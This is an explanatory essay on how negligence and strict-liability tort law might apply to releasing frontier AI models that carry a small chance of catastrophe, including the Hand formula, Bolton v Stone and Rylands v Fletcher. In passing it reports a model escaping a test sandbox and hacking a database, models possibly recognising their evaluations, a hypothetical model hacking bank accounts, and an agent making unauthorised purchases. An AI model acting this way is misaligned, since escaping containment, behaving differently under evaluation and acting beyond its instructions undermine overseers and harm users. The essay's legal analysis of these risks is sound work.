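# Negligence and precaution in releasing AI systems with a small chance of catastrophic harm

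## Small chances of very large harm and the legal terms that apply

Suppose a developer of the most capable AI models has just finished a new one. It writes software and answers questions about biology better than the company's earlier models. Most of the evidence suggests that it is safe. Testers found nothing alarming, and customers used the previous model for a year without a disaster. There is still a small chance that the new model will help cause mass death or billions of dollars in economic damage. The developer has to decide whether it may release the model, what it should do first, and how much of the risk it can fairly leave to everybody else.

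Developers already make decisions of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

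*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, distinguishes several kinds of release. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access to it, which lets the company watch for misuse, correct flaws and cut off users. It can open access in stages, starting for example with the organisations that run critical infrastructure, so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards. If the developer later discovers that it misjudged the risk, it can withdraw paid access but cannot recall published weights. Use inside the firm, called internal deployment, is not release, though it can also cause harm.

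### Three routes to a catastrophe

A person could misuse the model, for instance to make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, though Ramakrishnan notes that there is no successful case of AI-assisted biological terrorism on the public record.

A model could also malfunction by producing faulty code or false information where errors have serious consequences. The danger is greater when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself, because people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does damage.

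A system could also act outside its instructions. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells a model to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. Anthropic warned investors that systems might take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). A smaller incident of this kind happened in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked another company's database. Because this happened during testing, a decision not to release the model would not have prevented it.

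The evidence for the three routes is uneven. Attackers already use AI in real operations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts cybersecurity among the risks with robust evidence. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report only includes evidence from before December 2025, so it does not cover the July break-in.

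### Expected harm

The standard way to combine the chance of a harm with its size is to multiply them. Expected harm is the probability of a harm times its magnitude, added up over all the harms that might happen:

expected harm = (probability₁ × size₁) + (probability₂ × size₂) + …

If a release carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage and no other risk, its expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Likewise, a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths.

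Suppose an ordinary consumer product has ten million users, each with a 10% chance of losing $10,000 through some fault in it. About a million people lose money, and the expected harm is again $10 billion. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never differ from that figure by more than $30 million. The manufacturer can budget for it, an insurer can set a premium, and engineers can learn from a million failures.

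The AI release's expected harm of $10 billion is an average of a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm. The developer would have no earlier, smaller accidents to learn from, and there may be no firm or insurer large enough to pay. Two activities with the same expected harm can therefore call for quite different treatment, and much of the disagreement about AI releases is over how different that treatment should be.

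Even if each release has only a small chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe grows with the number of releases. If the industry makes thirty releases and each carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026).

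### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The 1% in these calculations is invented. A casino can work out the odds on a roulette wheel from how the wheel is built, and a life insurer can estimate death rates from millions of past lives. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the risk of a new AI model. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and a clean record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If each release carried a 1% risk, thirty releases would all be safe 74% of the time, and if each carried a 0.1% risk, they would all be safe 97% of the time. Thirty safe releases therefore do little to show which risk is the true one.

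Testing before release can miss some of a model's capabilities. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that its models may be aware of its evaluations, which significantly limits the company's ability to assess their safety. It also told them that some capabilities may come to light only after deployment and a serious incident. Ramakrishnan explains that outsiders can draw out abilities the developer never saw before release by training a model a little further or building extra software around it.

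Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is one informed person's judgement about AI as a whole, not a frequency, and no one can use it to calculate the risk of releasing a particular model.

Deep uncertainty is a condition in which the evidence does not support any single probability, though some estimates are still better than others. Suppose that well-informed people put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected harm then lies between $10 million and $10 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million and removes the whole risk is worth buying at the high end of that range but not at the low end. This makes it hard to apply any rule that weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it prevents, such as the Hand formula in negligence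 law.

### Tort law

If the harm happens, the injured will look to tort law, the rules for remedying harm that one party's wrongful or injurious conduct causes another. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), its purposes are to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. Tort law applies to new technologies by default, even where no statute addresses them. In Ramakrishnan's reading, negligence is the only part of it that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence is the tort of causing injury by failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk.

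Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating how criminals might use it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to write a computer worm that destroys millions of dollars' worth of property, which he could not have done without the system. A woman whose business lost its computers sues the developer, and she has to prove four things.

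The plaintiff must show that the developer owed her a duty. That is easy here, because everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower when the loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer's negligence leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may recover nothing under existing negligence doctrine.

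The plaintiff must next show breach, which means that the developer failed to take the care that a reasonable firm would take in the same circumstances ("reasonable care"). Her lawyers would point to the missing evaluation and the weak safeguards.

To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have occurred but for the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the developer could reasonably have anticipated this sort of injury. The second part is harder to prove when a criminal misuses the system, because courts tend to treat a third party's misuse as breaking the chain of causation if the defendant could not have foreseen it. AI companies will find it difficult to call misuse unforeseeable because they warn of it themselves. But van der Merwe and colleagues caution that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability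 even for foreseeable misuse.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered an injury that the law recognises, such as damage to her body or property. Someone whom the release endangered but did not harm generally has no claim. So in the 99 cases out of 100 in which nothing happens, a careless developer pays no more in damages than a careful one.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was, so the plaintiff does not have to prove breach. US courts apply it to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and in a partial form to sellers of defective products. If the developer in the worm case had tested the system thoroughly and installed the best safeguards anyone knew how to build, and the criminal had still got past them, the woman would lose a negligence claim. If a court applied strict liability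 to the release, she could recover her losses without showing that the developer did anything wrong.

### Payment after the harm and rules before it

A plaintiff who wins normally receives damages, a sum of money. Compensatory damages aim to restore her to her position before the harm. If a defendant carelessly destroys $3,000 worth of property, he owes $3,000, and a court may add something for pain and suffering. For especially egregious conduct, a court can also award punitive damages, an additional sum meant to punish the defendant. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, before the feared harm has happened. A group of nonprofits has asked a court in San Francisco for an injunction barring five companies from further developing the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's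 AI division*.

The same difference in timing appears throughout the law. Rules set before harm, which lawyers call ex ante regulation, specify what a developer must do before or while it releases a model, such as run certain tests or obtain a licence. An official can enforce them against a company that has hurt no one. Under liability after harm, or ex post liability, the developer chooses its own precautions and may have to pay damages if the model causes harm. This can prevent harm only if the developer foresees those damages and takes care to avoid them.

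Regulation and liability each have a weakness. A regulator that acts while the evidence is thin may fix the wrong requirements in place, but a government that waits for conclusive proof leaves the public exposed in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". A court can judge each case on its facts and with hindsight, but its award comes after the loss and is worth only what the defendant can pay. Anthropic has warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

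### Five positions and two questions

Lawyers, economists, philosophers and developers have given five main answers to the question of when the developer in the opening example may release its model and when it must pay for harm. Under negligence law, the developer may release the model if it has taken reasonable care, and it pays for harm only if it has not. Defenders of strict liability would also allow the release, but would make the developer pay for any harm it causes, however careful the developer was. Supporters of numerical risk thresholds would set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm in advance and forbid release above it. Supporters of precautionary duties would require protective action once a catastrophe is a serious possibility, even if nobody has proved the danger, and that action may include holding the model back. People who favour lighter duties believe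 that the benefits society would lose through heavy liability and advance restrictions would outweigh the harm prevented.

These camps disagree most about how people should act on a probability that nobody can measure well, and about what liability can achieve when the harm exceeds everything the developer owns.

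## Reasonable care as the test of a release

Under negligence law, the developer in the opening example may release its model once it has taken reasonable care. That leaves open how much care is reasonable when a release will probably do no harm but has a small chance of causing a disaster. American lawyers usually start to answer this with United States v. Carroll Towing Co., a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank.

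### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, carrying flour that belonged to the US government, was moored at a pier in Manhattan. A tug needed to get past, and the men working with it retied the barge's lines. The *Anna C* came loose, drifted into a tanker and sank. The owner's attendant had been away from the barge for twenty-one hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended.

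Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, compared three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the loss if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner was careless if

B < P × L

P × L is the expected harm from that one kind of accident. If a precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, a reasonable person takes it. Hand put no figures into his formula. He noted that the wartime harbour was crowded and crews were constantly moving barges, and concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during the working day.

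Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, and a firm can nearly always buy a little more safety. A court therefore has to apply the formula at the margin rather than to totals, comparing the extra cost of the next available precaution with the extra harm it would prevent.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a hypothetical model that could cause $200 billion in damage. Without a safety programme, the chance of that is 2%, so the expected harm is $4 billion. The developer can choose among three safety regimes.

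| Safety regime | Total cost | Risk that remains | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Ramakrishnan uses the figures to discuss a developer too poor to pay for the disaster, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Each step prevents far more harm than it costs, so a reasonable developer adopts the comprehensive regime. Even then, $200 million of expected harm remains. If the one-in-a-thousand disaster happens, the developer has a good defence, and the victims bear the $200 billion loss themselves.

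Comparing total cost with total harm prevented would give different answers. Suppose an engineer proposes a fourth regime, which would cost another $300 million and halve the remaining risk to 0.05%. The developer could decline it without being negligent, because the extra $300 million would prevent only $100 million of expected harm, even though the whole package would cost $500 million and prevent $3.9 billion. Totals can also make a careless firm look careful. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime could truthfully tell a jury that it had removed three quarters of the risk, but it would still have been negligent, because spending another $150 million would have prevented $800 million of expected harm.

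The answer depends on probabilities that Ramakrishnan made up, though they need not be exact. The comprehensive regime passes the test as long as the true risks are at least about a fifth of his figures. If they were a hundredth, only the basic regime would pass. Estimates of the risk from a new AI model could easily be that far off.

### What a jury hears

Jurors may decide a negligence case without hearing of the Hand formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the common law influence many judges, lists three primary factors in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions that would reduce the risk. These are Hand's P, L and B, but a jury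 weighs them along with all the other circumstances and does not have to multiply them. One jury might treat a small chance of mass death as worse than its expected value suggests, while another might dismiss it because it is so small.

The standard is the same for everyone who does the same kind of work. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that an unpaid hobbyist who builds models would have to know what any reasonably prudent model builder knows. A developer could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a common technique, or by citing industry custom if the whole industry was careless. But the standard would not require it to have adopted cutting-edge research that had not yet entered ordinary practice. That limit could matter a good deal at the frontier, where the most useful safeguard may be one that a research team described a few months earlier.

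Choi also warns that a reasonableness standard works badly where experts are deeply divided. People have tried for years to define reasonable software development, but they remain split into rival camps with little evidence that any one approach is safer. He is somewhat more hopeful about AI because the leading developers are few and build their models in similar ways. A statute can partly settle in advance what counts as reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, if a defendant broke a law meant to protect people from the sort of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence.

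### When a careful person may ignore a small risk

Two decisions by British judges deal with accidents that were possible but very unlikely. Neither binds an American court, but a developer whose AI system has a small chance of causing great harm faces much the same question.

In 1947 a batsman hit a ball out of a cricket ground in Manchester, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road about a hundred yards away. Balls had reached that road about six times in some thirty years and had never hurt anyone there. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club had not been negligent, because the risk of hitting somebody, though foreseeable, was so small. Lord Reid reasoned that a careful person considers both how likely an injury is and how serious it would be, and may do nothing if the risk is small enough.

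Under Hand's test, even a large risk can be acceptable if the burden of avoiding it is greater than the expected harm. Lord Reid, by contrast, did not think that the difficulty of taking precautions could excuse the club if the risk was substantial. He wrote that a club that could not play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan cites this remark to show that the choice to go ahead with an activity can itself be negligent.

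Lord Reid returned to small risks sixteen years later, in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967). In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship in Sydney Harbour, had carelessly let furnace oil spill into the water. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working and caught fire, damaging two other ships. Furnace oil is hard to light on water, and the trial judge found that a fire was possible only in very exceptional circumstances. The owners of the damaged ships still won their case in the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia.

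The decision depended on the lack of any good reason for running the risk. Lord Reid said that *Bolton v Stone* did not permit people to ignore every small risk. A reasonable person ignores one only for a good reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason, because stopping the spill would have cost nothing, while letting the oil escape wasted it and broke the law.

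*Bolton v Stone* would not help an AI developer much. The cricket ball was unlikely to hit anyone, and it could hurt only one person if it did. Lord Reid considered both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and a 0.1% chance of $200 billion in damage is enormous in severity despite its low likelihood. *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* would help an injured plaintiff most if the missing precaution was cheap, such as a test that the company already knew how to run or a filter that it had built and then switched off. The case is harder if the precaution was expensive, because a developer that declined to spend $150 million, or to hold back a useful product for a year, has a reason for its choice. To decide whether that reason was good enough, the court needs some estimate of the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L).

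### What a developer must foresee

The likelihood and severity of harm count against a developer only to the extent that a reasonable developer could have foreseen them. This test is awkward to apply to AI because developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line and often cannot predict how it will fail. If courts required the exact failure to be foreseeable, developers would escape liability for many of the failures that matter.

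Courts do not require the precise manner of an injury to have been foreseeable, Choi explains, as long as the developer should have foreseen harm of that general nature. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that ordered $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without any instruction that could justify the purchase. Although nobody could have predicted this particular purchase, it was easy to predict that an agent with a credit card might spend money against its user's wishes.

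Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that a model with truly unpredictable behaviour is an independent actor whose actions break the chain of causation between the developer and the victim. He thinks the developer would still be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. He finds the argument stronger when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. Ramakrishnan searched for a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks claiming impossibility would be self-defeating, because a company that admits it released a dangerous model whose risks it could not reduce invites punitive damages.

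Whether a harm counts as foreseeable still depends a good deal on how broadly a court describes it. A description as broad as "someone will misuse this model" covers almost any misuse, while one as narrow as "a student will use it to shut down this particular hospital" excludes nearly all of them. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and note that judges sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

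Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable also depends on the evidence. The owner of the wharf in Sydney sued over the same fire before the shipowners did, and lost in 1961 because, on the evidence in that case, nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The wharf owner's welders had set the oil alight, so the owner did not want to prove that anyone should have foreseen the fire. The shipowners had no reason to avoid that argument, and they persuaded the court that a fire was foreseeable.

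Ramakrishnan accepts that misuse is harder to foresee for a general-purpose model than for software that only drives a car, because people can misuse or modify the model in many more ways. The largest known dangers are easier to foresee, since developers already warn of them and most of the testing they disclose concerns them. A plaintiff would have more trouble showing that a developer should have foreseen a kind of catastrophe that nobody had yet described.

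### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it covers so many kinds of conduct. Many scholars of AI liability want to replace it with something stricter or more specialised.

Products liability, the body of rules on injuries from defective goods, applies when a business sells or distributes a product. An AI company could cause a catastrophe without doing either. For example, if it guards a model's weights badly and an employee steals them and uses the model to kill people, the company may have been negligent even though products liability does not apply. There is some precedent for a negligence claim like this. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008) the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A company could also lose control of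 weights while moving them. OpenAI once delivered a model's weights to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. A less careful delivery might have let an enemy intercept them.

Products liability may also fail to cover open release. If a company publishes weights to gain a commercial advantage, a court might count that as commercial distribution. If it has no commercial motive, products liability almost certainly does not apply. It almost certainly does not apply to internal deployment either. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that keeps a model to itself but uses it to sell other products on message boards. There, the model confirms a disturbed man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The company never sold or distributed the model, but it still had a duty to take reasonable care.

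This breadth matters for catastrophic risk because a stolen or escaped model could do as much damage as one on sale. It is an argument against relying on products liability alone, but a weaker argument against strict liability in general, because a legislature could write a strict rule that also covered storage and internal use.

Ramakrishnan objects to that broader rule because AI benefits people other than its developer. Suppose a developer must decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Many people will ask because they want to avoid harm, and a few will use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer has to pay for every such injury but receives little of the benefit of good answers, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified. In the Hand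 formula, the burden of refusing includes users' losses as well as the company's.

The same reasoning applies to a model that is good at finding flaws in software, which attackers could use to break into systems and defenders could use to repair them. Ramakrishnan argues that publishing the weights might be justified if the model would help defenders more, even though it would enable some attacks. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defence.

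The argument is easier to accept for medical questions than for catastrophes, because doctors and patients have some experience of what good medical information is worth. To justify a small chance of mass death, a developer would have to point to very large benefits, and its estimate of those benefits could be as speculative as the estimate of the danger. Lawsuits are expensive and juries make mistakes, so even under a negligence rule a developer may have to pay for a justified decision. Ramakrishnan concedes this and suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

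Ramakrishnan also values negligence suits because they bring out information about how a company behaved. To prove a breach, a plaintiff's lawyers have to find out which tests the company ran, what its staff warned about and what its executives decided. A plaintiff who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate. Ramakrishnan cites research on car recalls in which private lawsuits helped uncover dangerous defects. He also quotes a source saying that several studies have found that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more effectively than the money they lose.

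### Letting the model's behaviour prove the breach

Such an investigation is expensive, and the plaintiff needs an expert who can explain it to a jury. Many of the relevant experts work at AI companies or have close ties to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, employs several former employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ramakrishnan supposes that many such experts still have a financial stake in their former employers. Independent testers also depend on the companies for access to their models, so they have a reason not to testify against those companies.

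His solution is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a plaintiff proves that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge should let the jury decide whether the developer breached its duty of care, and the jury should be free to find a breach without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Judges already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". A pedestrian hit by a barrel that falls from a warehouse window does not have to find out who mishandled it, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows when people are careful.

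The jury may draw this inference but does not have to. The company can still present its test results, and the plaintiff still has to prove that the model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the company would lose on breach unless it proved it had been careful.

Much would depend on what counted as a malfunction. Courts could include behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. They could also look to the clear safety expectations of users and the public, or to the developer's own specific intentions for the model. A medical chatbot that invents plainly false information has malfunctioned. But if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, the patient's family should have to prove fault, because a careful developer's chatbot could make the same mistake.

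In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first lawsuits over a chatbot, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit and held that the chatbot was a product for purposes of products liability. Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some initial evidence that plaintiffs in such cases will be able to reach a jury even without his doctrine. The evidence is slight, since at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The company and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided what reasonable care required.

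The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, shows what plaintiffs now try to prove. It alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged Adam Raine, a teenager, before he died by suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved the launch of the model, GPT-4o, to May 13, 2024 to beat Google by one day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The complaint also alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that the model had passed thorough testing, including on mental health. It also alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on whether the chatbot caused his death. These are the two sides' claims, not a court's findings.

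With a malfunction doctrine, the plaintiffs in *Raine* could take the question of breach to a jury by proving that the chatbot had encouraged Adam Raine, without first establishing what happened in the week before the launch. One advantage of negligence is that it gives plaintiffs a reason to investigate. They would have less need to do so under this doctrine, but Ramakrishnan argues that they would investigate anyway, because proof of serious misconduct can bring punitive damages. He also thinks it is probably wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits everyone else.

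The doctrine would be useful after a catastrophe in which a model acted outside its instructions. For example, a model might hack into a power grid on its own initiative, which would be a crime if a person did it. The doctrine would be harder to apply when a person misuses a model. If a criminal lies about his purpose and the model writes him good code, the model may have worked as its maker intended. His victims would probably have to prove in the ordinary way that the safeguards were inadequate.

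Victims would also have to prove that better safeguards would have made a difference. If the company skipped a test, they must show that the test would probably have revealed the danger and led the company to fix or withhold the model. This is hard to prove for an opaque system and a rare event. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of negligence is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and such an accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Judges may be less generous after a catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that they sometimes limit liability for large-scale harm because they think enormous liability is unfair or bad for society.

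A disaster that consists mainly of lost money presents a different problem, because the duty of care for purely financial loss is narrow. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be fraud or another intentional wrong if a human did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support. New York's highest court let a claim go ahead against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he might.

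### Why a company may prefer not to know

Negligence law gives a developer a reason to test its model, since a company breaches its duty of care if it skips a test that a reasonable company would have run. It also gives the developer a reason not to test, since a company that never ran the test has no worrying result to hand over in a lawsuit. Such a result can help a plaintiff prove that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew this, and this knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages.

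Ramakrishnan regards this as a serious defect in relying on lawsuits to control AI. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation, but in many dangerous industries a regulator can order tests and require companies to report hazards. He sees no comparable system for AI developers in the United States. The public also depends unusually heavily on AI companies to discover what their models can do, because those companies hold so much of the expertise and technology.

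The incentive can even favour a more dangerous kind of release. A company's logs may record what a criminal does with a model on its servers, but if he downloads published weights, his victims may never be able to prove which model he used. Under negligence, the company has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the open release careless. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would remove that deterrent and would not end the reluctance to investigate, since evidence of misconduct would still lead to larger awards.

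It is hard to tell how strongly companies respond to these incentives. OpenAI has published findings that a cautious lawyer might have preferred to keep private, such as its June 2026 report on biological threats. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies do not act purely out of narrow self-interest, but he thinks it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than the makers of other dangerous products.

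Legislatures could change the incentive somewhat. Ramakrishnan suggests damages beyond compensation when a developer harms someone after failing to look for the harm, disclose it, or hire competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers who had failed to hire such evaluators could be personally liable. These penalties would still depend on a successful lawsuit after someone had been hurt, and he doubts they would be enough.

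He concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and must give government officials or independent firms the power to check that they do it properly. In September 2024 he had argued in the Wall Street Journal for regulating AI through tort law, because he thought detailed rules might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging.

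## Liability whatever care was taken

In Ramakrishnan's example, even the comprehensive safety regime leaves a 0.1% chance of a $200 billion disaster. The victims would bear that loss under negligence law, while the developer would bear it under strict liability. Some legal scholars want courts or legislatures to add releasing frontier models (the most capable models of their time) to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making liability the main tool for controlling AI risk.

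### From a flooded mine to a two-part test

The rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they found disused mine shafts but did not seal them properly. When they filled the reservoir, water burst into the shafts and flooded a nearby coal mine that Thomas Fletcher worked. Rylands had not known about the shafts and had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay. The judges reasoned that a person who brings something onto his land that is likely to do damage if it escapes must keep it in at his own risk, at least when he is putting the land to a "non-natural" use.

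American judges developed this into a rule about dangerous activities in general, and the American Law Institute summarised it in section 520 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). A court weighs six factors:

1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property
2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great
3. whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk
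4. how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
5. whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Henson (2024) writes in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that an activity does not need to meet all six factors, but that meeting only one is not enough. According to the Institute's commentary, the essential question is whether the risk is so unusual, in its size or circumstances, that whoever creates it should pay for the harm even after taking reasonable care.

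In section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, the Institute cut the list to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. This test is narrower because an activity must meet both requirements, whereas under section 520 a court can let a strong factor make up for a weak one. Henson notes that most courts still use section 520, and that most of those courts begin with its third factor.

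In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car had leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The railway that ran the yard had to pay nearly $1 million for the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. As far as anyone could tell, the car had leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it properly. Care would have prevented the accident, so the threat of a negligence suit was enough to encourage care, and Posner saw "no need to switch to strict liability". Strict liability exists for accidents that care cannot prevent, where the only way to reduce the danger may be to move the activity, do it less often, or not do it at all.

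Under Posner's reasoning, a developer that causes a disaster by skipping a standard test would face an ordinary negligence claim. Strict liability matters for the residual risk that remains after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution.

### The factors applied to a frontier model

The size of the possible harm is the factor that most clearly favours strict liability. The degree of risk favours it less clearly, since a 0.1% chance of disaster is not high in the ordinary sense. But under the commentary on section 520, an activity can be abnormally dangerous even though an accident is comparatively unlikely, if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. A judge would still need some reason to believe that the chance was as high as 0.1% rather than one in a billion.

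Developers' statements support the third factor. A company that tells investors it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate would struggle to argue later that reasonable care removes the risk. Under the commentary, the risk need only remain after reasonable precautions, even if some conceivable precaution could remove it.

It can be hard to tell a risk that care cannot remove from one that nobody has yet tried hard enough to remove. Henson's main example is a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' future costs instead of their medical needs, so it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. When researchers and the manufacturer changed what the program predicted, they reduced the measured bias by 84%. Henson suggests that the other 16% may be a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate.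 But the reduction came from one fairly simple change, and she gives little evidence that further work could not have removed more. A frontier model is a better example for her argument, because nobody knows how to make one fully reliable.

Common usage is the most disputed factor. Section 520's commentary defines a common activity as one that most people, or many people in the community, customarily carry on, which includes driving but not blasting. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly uncommon because they require enormous computing power. He expects the dispute under section 20 to be over the other requirement, that the activity pose a highly significant risk even with reasonable care.

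Weil may be too confident about common usage. According to the commentary on section 20, an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it on. Its example is electricity, which a single firm may supply to nearly every home. An AI company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users looks more like the electricity company than like a blasting contractor. Weil could answer that people have accepted chatbots, but not models that can help to design a pathogen. The commentary explains the common-usage requirement partly by people's tendency to tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. Henson adds that the public can hardly have accepted the risks of AI systems when it often does not know who is using them or for what.

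Dangerous capabilities may be uncommon now, but Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including some outside the United States, to build models with them. Under section 20, victims could then lose the protection of strict liability because more companies were imposing the same risk on them. This is a good reason to doubt the requirement that an activity be uncommon. The economist Steven Shavell rejected it in a 2018 article, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, and Henson would drop it for AI. A legislature could do so, but a judge who follows section 20 must apply the requirement.

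The remaining two factors give little support to strict liability. A model that people everywhere can reach over the internet has no particular location, and Henson would drop that factor too. Value to the community counts against strict liability if the model is very useful, although the Institute left this factor out of the two-part test in section 20. A court that used section 520 could reasonably impose strict liability or decline to. Under section 20, the plaintiff would probably need to persuade the judge to define the activity narrowly, as the release of a model with specific catastrophic capabilities.

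Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities also traditionally covers only physical harm, meaning injuries and damage to property. Harm from a pathogen or an explosion at a chemical plant would qualify, but losses from fraud or data theft might not, even if they reached billions of dollars.

### Why its supporters want the developer to pay

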